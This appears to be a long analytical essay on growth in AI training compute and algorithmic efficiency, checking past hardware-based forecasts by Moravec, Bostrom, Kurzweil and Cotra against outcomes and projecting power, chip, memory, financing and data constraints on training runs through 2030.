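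| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Pretraining at 10^19 FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.9× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining at the scale of notable models, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.5–2.8× |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess in 2026 | 10× (80% interval 2–50×) |
| MIRI | Catching up with an existing level, 2023–2025 | 16–60× |

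The last row shows how quickly the training compute needed to match an earlier model falls. Matching a model is easier than reaching its level of performance for the first time, because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of a larger model's performance with 3 percent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. A rapid fall is therefore better evidence of how soon others can copy a capability than of how fast the leading developers advance.

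Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score fell 13-fold a year, six times as fast as the price of compute. This figure excludes the cost of training, and developers can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training it.

### The dispute over separating compute from methods

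When new methods work better at larger scale, there is no single correct way to divide credit for the combined gain between methods and compute. As a rough illustration, in Gundlach and colleagues' figures, improved methods gave a gain of about 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP and 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a level of compute 1.3 million times higher. On a logarithmic scale, methods account for 13 percent of the combined gain if they are improved before compute is increased, and 37 percent if compute is increased first. Averaging the two, as Shapley values do, gives 25 percent but does not remove the ambiguity.

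Gundlach and colleagues think progress in methods could slow substantially if compute stopped growing, because many gains appear only at large scale and researchers might not notice a promising method in small tests. Experiments also take a lot of compute. At OpenAI in 2024, they probably used much more than final training runs did.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the argument but expects the effect to be small, because companies probably compare each model with the previous year's methods, not with LSTMs. In an invented example, a company trains on 10^25 FLOP one year and 3 × 10^25 the next. The old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the measured gain is 3.3-fold. At the old scale of 10^25 FLOP, the new methods might match what the old methods achieve with 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5-fold.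 About three-quarters of the measured progress, on a logarithmic scale, would therefore remain with compute held constant. Calculating the true share would require data that the companies have not published.

Recent evidence from Anthropic is hard to interpret for the same reason. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much the company's AI systems speed up its research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the increase but found no decisive evidence (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered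 most informative.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that such a speed-up rules out the strictest view, that extra research labour is useless without a matching increase in compute. Compute could still become a bottleneck later. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation for the speed-up. The pace of OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. Its speed-up would then be a one-time gain from a new method and the compute used for it, and much less of it would be due to AI doing research.

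Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that one threshold in Anthropic's safety policy applies only if progress has doubled in speed and AI's contribution to research, rather than growth in compute, plausibly explains the doubling. Training old and new methods at several levels of compute and comparing the gains at each would provide better evidence. Companies that already fit scaling curves for their own models could do much of this, and Davidson has asked them to publish the results.

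## Past forecasts built on computing growth, checked

A hardware-based forecast of AI combines a date by which computers should reach a certain speed or price with the assumption that some ability will follow. Either part can be wrong on its own, since computers may reach the target on time without being able to do anything new, or the ability may appear on quite different hardware.

### Moravec's estimate from the retina

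In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye.

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each carries a signal about edges or movement in one patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images a second.
2. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Doing the retina's job therefore takes 100 × 1 million × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
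3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so imitating it should take about 100 million MIPS.

Moravec thought machines as capable as people would make economic sense only when their hardware cost about $1,000, because people would otherwise be cheaper. He predicted this would happen in the 2020s. Personal computers ran at a little over 100 MIPS in 1997, according to *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), so their speed had to rise a millionfold, or 20 doublings. Doubling every year, the pace of the late 1990s, would have taken until 2017, and doubling every 18 months would have taken until 2027.

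The third step is the weakest. It assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, and that programs could imitate it as efficiently. Moravec supported this with Deep Blue, whose chess chips did the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Garry Kasparov's brain was only a thirtieth as efficient at chess as at the tasks it evolved for. But nobody had measured that fraction, so Deep Blue's performance could also have been consistent with a very different estimate for the brain. The amount of computing a skill needs also depends on the program. If a modern chess program could have matched Kasparov on a 1994 personal computer, as Thompson and colleagues report, about 30 MIPS would have been enough, a hundred-thousandth of what Deep Blue used.

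### What $1,000 buys

Hardware reached the forecast speed on time. *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* (Grace, 2015) used an empirical conversion between MIPS and flops to equate 100 million MIPS with about 30 teraflops. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 3080, a gaming graphics card released at $699 in September 2020, has a peak of 29.8 teraflops at 32-bit precision. An H100 at $30,000 provides 33 teraflops per $1,000 at 16-bit precision.

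Without graphics chips, the forecast would have come true later than predicted. Grace quotes a 2009 article in which Moravec estimated a home computer's speed at about 10,000 MIPS. That was 100 times the 1997 figure, or one doubling every 22 months, and he now expected closing the remaining gap to take another 20 or 30 years.

The RTX 3080's 10 gigabytes of memory fall far short of the 100 terabytes Moravec allowed for the brain, at one byte for each of its 100 trillion connections. He had also observed that computers always had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, but AMD's MI300X has one byte for every 6,800 FLOP/s.

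Computers reached the speed Moravec estimated was needed for human-level ability, but they did not achieve that ability. By 2015 anyone could rent 30 teraflops for about $3 an hour, and Grace noted that if Moravec's estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun.

One reason it had not is that the calculation leaves out training. It was a reasonable estimate of the computing power needed to run a capable model. A language model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and writes 50 tokens a second does 2 × 10^11 × 50 = 10^13 FLOP/s, a third of the converted figure of 30 teraflops. But at 30 teraflops, training GPT-6 Astra would take about a million years. Moravec did expect factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, to train programs that engineers would then copy into many robots, but he did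 not account for these computers when he calculated the date. Such a computer would need about four months to train GPT-3 and 1,000 years to train GPT-6 Astra.

The $1,000 threshold was also much too strict. Moravec doubted that anyone would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to develop one artificial human. But once a model can be copied, its owner can spread the training cost over millions of users. Grace calculated that even without copying, a computer that replaced a $50-an-hour worker for three years would be worth about $1 million. AI companies have spent far more than both sums, and Colossus 2 alone cost about $36 billion.

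### Bostrom's and Kurzweil's dates

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took Moravec's figure of about 10^14 operations a second as the low end of a range. For the high end, he assumed that a computer would have to simulate every neuron, and multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal to get roughly 10^17. He then projected supercomputer speeds forward from the fastest machine of 1997, assuming that they would double every 12 or 18 months.

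In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) estimated that the human brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second per connection. He predicted when supercomputers would reach that speed and when $1,000 of hardware would.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Expected | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
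| Bostrom, supercomputer, low estimate | 10^14 | 2004–2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom, supercomputer, high estimate | 10^17 | 2015–2024 | 2018 |
| Kurzweil, supercomputer | 2 × 10^16 | By 2010 | 2013 |
| Kurzweil, $1,000 of hardware | 2 × 10^16 | About 2023 | Not yet |

The forecast dates for supercomputers held up well because the leading machine's speed kept doubling about once a year until 2013. Bostrom had guessed that Moore's law would lose its predictive power after about 2012, close to when that growth slowed. Both men trusted too much in IBM's plans for a petaflop machine in 2005, as the first one, Roadrunner, came in 2008.

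The price forecast failed badly. At the H100's 2023 price, $1,000 bought 3.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s at 16 bits, about a six-hundredth of what Kurzweil expected. His formula was

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula has the year in an exponent within an exponent, so the growth it predicts speeds up, from 1.8× a year in 2000 to 2.1× in 2023. The H100's price implies growth of only about 1.5× a year from the formula's value for 2000, 2.5 billion. If computing per dollar keeps rising at the recent rate for AI chips, 1.49× a year, $1,000 will buy 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s in about 2039.

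Kurzweil also predicted that transistors on flat chips would stop shrinking by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would take over. Around 2002, he said the change was "ten or 15 years" away. Kurzweil (2007) expected a carbon nanotube circuit to be on the market within a year. Stacked memory did arrive by 2019, but it has not replaced flat processors. Transistors are still shrinking, and nanotube logic is still at the research stage.

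Bostrom and Kurzweil were broadly right that computers would become more capable, but wrong about how it would happen. Bostrom expected neuroscientists to learn enough about the brain's learning methods by about 2012 for engineers to copy them. He thought that backpropagation, the procedure behind the backward pass in training, scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers have since used it to train models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Kurzweil expected computers to read and understand text on their own by the 2010s and then to read through the world's literature. Language models did something close to that around 2020, although $1,000 of hardware was hundreds of times slower than he had predicted. Their developers compensated by buying thousands of chips.

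### Cotra's estimate of training compute

In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra estimated when a developer could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would greatly speed up science and economic growth.

Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a model with 2020's methods. She based this estimate on six biological comparisons, or anchors, which together span more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*. The largest, about 10^45 FLOP, covers all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that she divided 90 percent of the probability among the anchors and kept 10 percent for the possibility that all were far too low. She then projected how quickly cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms would make it possible to train such a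 model.

The forecast was about a 15 percent probability of transformative AI by 2036, with a median date of about 2050, as Cotra (2022) recalled in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*. In that update, she raised the probability to 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. She had decided that AI able to automate AI research would be transformative enough, which was a lower threshold than she had used before.

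The 2026 essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* checks the inputs to Cotra's forecast against Epoch AI's data. Her figures for spending and the price of compute were roughly right, though she ignored that training runs were getting longer. The large error was in algorithms, which she expected to become 1.3× as efficient each year, while the measured rate was 3.0×. Effective compute grew 10.7× a year instead of the expected 3.6×. Over six years, those rates compound to 1.5 million-fold and 2,200-fold growth.

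Cotra relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, meaning efficiency improved 1.7× a year. She lowered that rate because she thought researchers could make faster progress on a narrow benchmark than on general ability. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. The anchors drew much of the criticism but affected the forecast less. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, keeping only the most plausible anchor, which is based on the human brain, hardly changes the forecast.

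*Takeoff speeds update crunch time* reports that a later model by Tom Davidson, which builds on Cotra's, predicts full automation of the economy around 2030 when given newer growth rates. That is a good reason to doubt the 2050 median, but it doesn't show that the median was wrong, because it compares one forecast with another. The 3.0× figure is also less certain than a chip price, because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely.

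Revised forecasts can also overshoot. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the best models would reach a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. Weeks later, she raised her guess to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is much closer to her original guess, although METR had switched to harder tasks.

### Lohn and Musser's warning of a slowdown

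Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, extended OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling trend to show that it could not last. At 2021 cloud prices, the next training run on the trend would have cost about $450 million. They also calculated when later runs would cost as much as some of the most expensive projects in history.

| Cost of a single training run | Date on the trend |
|---|---|
| $3.5 billion, the National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory | October 2022 |
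| $13.25 billion, the search for the Higgs boson | May 2023 |
| $450 billion, a year of the Apollo programme as a share of today's economy | October 2024 |
| The entire US gross domestic product | June 2026 |

Even if compute per dollar had doubled every two years, the last date would have moved only to May 2027. Chips would have run out even earlier, because by December 2025 one training run would have needed every GPU in every data centre for three years.

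Lohn and Musser correctly concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it had not already. Continuing the trend would have required about 10^31 FLOP by September 2026, roughly 10,000 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train in 2025, close to the cost the trend implied for the end of 2021.

This was an easy forecast to get right, because growth had already fallen below the trend. GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted for its release date. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* had pointed out that returning to the trend would take about 100 times GPT-3's compute.

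Lohn and Musser were less accurate about what would follow. They expected progress to depend much more on algorithms and specialised applications, and advised governments to favour training researchers over buying computing power. Algorithms did improve quickly, but the compute used in the largest training run also grew about 3,100-fold after GPT-3. Lohn and Musser cited experts who doubted that developers could spread training over many more chips, and thought shorter number formats were close to their practical limit. Developers have since trained on far more chips, often with 8-bit numbers.

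Money was less of a constraint than forecasters expected. Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) notes that AI companies' annual revenues had reached tens of billions of dollars and single data centres cost similar amounts. In 2022, Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* also predicted a return to slower growth, but started from a doubling time of 6 months (4× a year) instead of 3.4 months. Training compute for language models has grown by an average of 5× a year since 2020, so the fitted trend does not yet show a slowdown.

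### How much the record can prove

These forecasts are not independent tests. Bostrom took his low estimate from Moravec, and the notes to *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century* list Moravec's data among the sources for a later version of Kurzweil's price chart. All the forecasts describe the same industry, so a change such as the rise of graphics chips affects several of them at once.

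Estimates of the brain's computing power vary so widely that one successful forecast is only weak evidence for the estimate behind it. In 2015, Grace priced the hardware needed to match a brain under several of these estimates and got figures between $3 and $1 trillion an hour. With a range that wide, at least one estimate was likely to look right whenever capable AI appeared.

Hardware trend lines predicted supercomputer speeds well over 10 to 20 years, but predicted prices less well. The largest mistakes were about things people could change in response to results. Moravec assumed that nobody would pay for an expensive artificial mind, and Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve slowly. Both errors made AI seem further away. Kurzweil's error about prices made it seem closer, though higher spending partly hid the error.

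Few of the predictions about ability have reached their target dates. According to *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025), Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, which was wrong, and later moved the date to 2040. The same source gives Kurzweil's predicted date as the late 2020s. Bostrom made a case for superintelligence by 2033, though in 2008 he put the probability below 50 percent.

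## Projections to 2030 and the constraints on them

To project growth to June 2030, Pilz and colleagues started from Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, and compounded each of their measured growth rates for 5.25 years.

| | Colossus, March 2025 | Growth per year | Growth over 5.25 years | June 2030 | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, 16-bit | 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s | 2.5× | 123× | 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s |
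| AI chips | 200,000 | 1.6× | 11.8× | 2.4 million | 2 million |
| Hardware cost | $7 billion | 1.9× | 29× | $203 billion | $200 billion |
| Power | 300 megawatts | 2.0× | 38× | 11 gigawatts | 9 gigawatts |

Rounding explains all the differences except the one for power. Pilz and colleagues also describe the power trend as a doubling every 13 months. That rate gives 8.6 gigawatts and is probably the one they used.

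If speed doubled each year instead of growing 2.5×, the leading machine of 2030 would reach 7.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, less than a third of the speed projected at 2.5×. If it grew 2.7× a year, the rate for company-owned machines, the leading machine would reach 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP/s.

Pilz and colleagues made a projection for June 2026 too, and Colossus 2 has beaten it on every measure.

| | Projected for June 2026 | Colossus 2 in 2026 |
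|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 500,000 | 1.1 million |
| AI chips | 300,000 | 440,000 |
| Power | 600 megawatts | 946 megawatts, without cooling |
| Cost | $14 billion | $36 billion |

The costs are not fully comparable, because the projection excludes buildings and the $36 billion may include them. From this higher starting point, growth of only 2× a year would bring the leading machine to about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP/s by June 2030, close to the original projection. Sites under construction also keep pace with the projection until 2028. The projected figure for June 2028 is 3 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by January of that year.

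### How large a training run could be

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each constraint would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Expected by 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
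| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays between chips | Similar to current hardware | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Taking these together, they judged that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, was feasible. They expected power to be the first limit and chips the second. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, extrapolates the trend in training compute to 10^29 FLOP. A run of that size would need about 10 gigawatts and a cluster costing about $200 billion.

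The 2024 study assumed that training compute would grow 4× a year from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. At that rate, the largest run would have reached 8 × 10^26 FLOP in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released that month, used about 9.4 × 10^26, so the projection has held so far. But most of the growth came early, as Grok 4 was already far above the projected level in July 2025.

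Compute for the largest training run would now have to grow 3.5× a year to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030. At 3× a year, the average since GPT-4, it would reach 1.1 × 10^29 FLOP. At the slower pace between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, it would reach only 10^28 FLOP.

Developers already have the hardware for larger training runs. Running at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed, Colossus 2 could do 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, more than three times GPT-6 Astra's total. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expected Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin site to be able to complete more than 225 GPT-4-size runs a month by the end of 2027. Nine months at that rate would total about 4 × 10^28 FLOP, a fifth of the run judged feasible for 2030.

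### Electricity and training at several sites

The 2024 study estimated the power needed for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP as follows.

1. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s. Each needs about 1,700 watts, including servers and cooling, for a total of 27 megawatts.
2. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times as large.
3. Chips would be 4 times as efficient by then, 8-bit numbers would double the gain, and the run would last 3 times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24.
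4. The result is 27 megawatts × 5,000 / 24, or about 6 gigawatts.

The estimate depends heavily on the longer run. If runs stay as short as Llama's 72 days, the same calculation gives 17 gigawatts.

No single site is close to either figure. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, first in November 2026, with 1.04 gigawatts for its computing hardware. The largest site under construction, Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2.26 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2028. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at one site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. Growth from New Carlisle to Fairwater Wisconsin would be slower, with a doubling time of 16 months if construction stays on schedule. Companies could still start larger sites, since some have gone from empty land to a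 working data centre in under two years.

Connecting to the grid takes longer than building a power plant. In the United States, developers can build gas and solar plants in less than two years, but a new plant waits about five years for a grid connection, and a new transmission line takes about ten. Power plants are also cheap compared with chips. An H100 costs about $17,000 per kilowatt of power it needs, while a gas plant costs $900 to $2,500 per kilowatt. AI companies therefore have good reason to build their own generators, as Colossus 2's owner did.

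AI developers can also spread a training run over several sites. Each site processes part of a batch of tokens, and the sites then combine their corrections to the model's parameters. Light in an optical fibre takes 55 milliseconds to travel an 11,000-kilometre loop around the major American data centres, and combining the corrections takes two trips around the loop, so a 300-day run has time for 240 million exchanges. With 60 million tokens in each batch, that would allow a run of 6 × 10^31 FLOP, so distance is not a serious obstacle.

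Link capacity matters more. For a model with 16 trillion 8-bit parameters, each exchange sends about 256 trillion bits. A single network switch running at 51.2 terabits per second would take five seconds to send this, which would limit a 300-day run to 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI expected links between sites to have roughly 80 to 400 times that capacity by 2030, enough for at least 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

Google reportedly trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres. *Data Centers 2026*, by datacenterrichness, describes training across campuses as a growing industry focus and points to Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus. Reinforcement learning makes distributed training easier because separate sites can generate practice attempts without exchanging corrections after every batch.

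In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that one company might gather about 8 gigawatts for a training run in this way, assuming that AI data centres in the United States would grow from about 3 gigawatts in 2023 to 30 in 2030. That growth assumption now looks cautious, because the AI chips sold worldwide by January 2026 already needed about 20 gigawatts, including their servers and cooling. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI alone expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027.

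### Chips, packaging and memory

The main bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2024 were high-bandwidth memory and packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. Printing circuits was a smaller constraint, because the two million H100s expected that year needed only about 5 percent of the capacity that TSMC, Nvidia's manufacturer, had for chips of that generation. TSMC planned to expand packaging by 60 percent a year through 2026, and Epoch AI expected production of AI processors to grow 30 to 100 percent a year.

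Quarterly chip sales, measured by computing capacity, have grown 2.5× a year since 2024. If capacity per chip grew 1.4 to 1.6× a year, the number of chips sold grew roughly 60 to 80 percent a year, well within the expected range. Epoch AI sees some signs of slower growth, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents for several months. OpenAI used about 1.74 million in December 2025. If it continued to quadruple its capacity every year, it would have 20 million in late 2027, but it also needs chips for experiments and customers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's paying customers ran into usage limits and outages in the spring of 2026 because the company had too little capacity. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* summarises a May 2026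 analysis which found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply.

Serving users competes with training for chips, but it also makes training more worthwhile. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute to train a model and 100 to run it. Epoch AI estimates that training with ten times the compute can cut the compute needed to run the model to about a tenth, with no loss of quality. The developer could then use 10 units for each and get the same result with about a fifth of the total compute. Developers who reason this way will expand both together.

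Memory became scarce for everyone in 2026, after manufacturers had increased their output of high-bandwidth memory partly by making less ordinary memory. The market researcher IDC estimated that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders took about half of available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC expected average smartphone prices to rise about 29 percent in 2026 and shipments of phones and PCs to fall about 14 percent.

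AI companies can't rely on displacing other buyers for much longer. Taking the other half of the memory supply would double their share, enough for about nine months of growth at 2.5× a year if memory per unit of computing stayed the same. After that, manufacturers would have to build new factories. In 2024 one analyst firm expected output of high-bandwidth memory to grow 45 percent a year until 2028. At that rate, the total speed of AI chips could keep growing 2.5× a year only if they did more arithmetic per byte of memory, which would suit training better than generating text for users.

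### Money

The 2030 machine projected by Pilz and colleagues would need about $90 billion of buildings and $200 billion of hardware, or $290 billion in total. The New Carlisle data center cost about $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI, and at the same price per gigawatt the 9-gigawatt machine would also cost about $290 billion. Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave a higher estimate of up to $50 billion per gigawatt, The Information reports, which would put the machine at up to $450 billion.

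Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. The five technology companies that own most of the world's AI chips pay for much of it. In June, Epoch AI projected that in the third quarter their combined investment would exceed the cash their operations generated. Further growth in spending therefore depends increasingly on borrowing.

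AI revenue has grown faster than expected. In its 2025 report, Epoch AI assumed that the leading developers' revenue would keep growing about 3× a year and exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November but had barely changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). The two companies' combined revenue of roughly $100 billion would reach $800 billion by the end of 2029 even if it only doubled each year.

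Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic gained access to hardware it could not afford to buy. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company, which buys Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors accepted 5.75 percent interest on the largest part of the backed debt but wanted 8.5 percent on the unbacked part, which would be repaid last. Developers borrowed another $15.2 billion for five data centres, and Google partly guaranteed the rent.

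Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. There is good evidence for this over the next few years, since investors lent much of this money before Anthropic's revenue surged. But the arrangement also concentrates risk, because if demand for AI fell sharply, Broadcom could lose sales and have to repay its customer's lenders at the same time.

Money becomes a much tighter limit towards 2030. Once OpenAI and Anthropic use most of the world's AI chips, their computing capacity can grow only as fast as the world total. For that total to grow 4× a year while computing per dollar rises 1.49× a year, spending would have to grow 2.7× a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of today's world output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

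### Data and the length of a run

At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use about 800 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text after removing duplicates, and much of that text is poor. Images and video might add the equivalent of another 400 trillion, though nobody knows how much they would improve a model's other abilities.

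Developers can also generate data, as they already do in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 on tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems, from which the model generated trillions of tokens. The 2024 study estimated that generating an entire high-quality training set might take about as much compute as the training itself. A shortage of text is therefore unlikely to stop growth in compute, but more of that compute may go into subjects where answers are easy to check.

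A training run can also be too long to be worthwhile, because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve 3× a year and hardware per dollar 1.35×, so waiting a year makes each dollar about 4.05 times as productive. If a run lasts T years and has to finish by a fixed date, its result is proportional to

T × 4.05^(−T)

This is largest when T = 1 / ln 4.05 years, or 8.6 months. Faster progress shortens the best run length, which would be 4.6 months if methods improved 10× a year.

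Training time for the largest language models grew about 1.4× a year after 2020, and on that trend it would reach the limit around May 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year unless developers added chips faster. The slowdown may have already started, since *AI in 2030* cites reports that the largest runs had settled at around two months. In that case, developers could still make a one-off increase of about fourfold in the length of their runs.

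Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulated H100 clusters began to lose efficiency at runs of 2 × 10^28 FLOP. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be ten times larger, so the projection also depends on faster links between chips or larger batches.

### Capabilities if growth continues or slows

A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use about 210 times as much compute as GPT-6 Astra. The earlier estimate was that multiplying training compute by g adds 6.5 × ln g points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the extra compute would add about 35 points. A run of only 10^28 FLOP would add about 15. Better methods would increase both gains. For comparison, GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart.

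*AI in 2030* predicts abilities by extending trends in benchmark scores. It expects AI in 2030 to write complex scientific software from a plain description and help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs. It cites proving a substantial new theorem without help as an example of a task on which AI had made little progress. That changed within about a year. In October 2026 OpenAI posted an unreleased model's solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Extending benchmark trends did not predict this change because the scores had not yet begun to rise.

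How much companies will invest is just as hard to predict. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives three scenarios for the largest training cluster of 2030.

| Hardware cost in 2030 | What would lead to it |
|---|---|
| $30 billion | AI progress disappoints, and companies stop after finishing the clusters under construction |
| $200 billion | Investment and revenue continue to grow at recent rates |
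| $1 trillion | Investors expect widespread automation soon, and builders avoid the usual delays |

Colossus 2 has already cost about as much as the cluster in the lowest scenario, which makes that scenario look too pessimistic unless investment falls.

Growth could also slow because bigger projects take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a best guess that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between starting a project and releasing the product. This would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. Construction has shown little sign of such delays so far, since OpenAI tripled its data centre power in both 2024 and 2025.

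Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how slower growth in compute would affect METR's time horizons. In their model, horizons depend on training compute and algorithms, and improvements in algorithms depend on investment in compute. Because horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that the growth rate of horizons is proportional to that of compute. Using OpenAI's compute projection, they found that AI would reach 80 percent reliability on month-long tasks seven years later than a simple extrapolation of the trend would suggest.

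A simpler example shows why the delay is so long. Suppose horizons double every 7 months while compute grows 5× a year. If compute growth falls to 2× a year, its logarithmic rate falls to 43 percent of its earlier value (ln 2 / ln 5). If horizon growth slows in proportion, horizons double every 16 months. Going from the one-hour horizon of early 2025 to a working month, about 167 hours, takes 7.4 doublings. Those doublings would take until mid-2029 at the faster rate and until 2035 at the slower one.

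Horizons have since grown faster than this. They stood at 27 hours in November 2026, and at the latest pace of doubling every 3.6 months they would reach a working month by about September 2027. The speed-up fits the model if growth in reinforcement learning compute caused it, but contradicts the model if algorithms improved without a proportional increase in compute. If the proportional rule still held and compute growth dropped to 2× immediately, horizons would reach a working month about a year later, in September 2028.

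Both dates apply only to software tasks like METR's. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of METR's chart, points out this limit.

### Patel and Erdil in November 2026

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

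Two weeks later, in a debate Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. The two forecasts differ partly because matching AI researchers requires skill at one kind of work, most of it done on computers, while full automation includes every job.

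The forecasts also imply different things about compute. Patel's first date is around the end of 2028, so the AI would have to be developed mostly on hardware that companies have already built or started to build. The constraints expected around 2030 would come too late to prevent it. But the forecast depends on AI research advancing as mathematics did, even though testing an idea in AI, unlike checking a proof, often takes a large training experiment.

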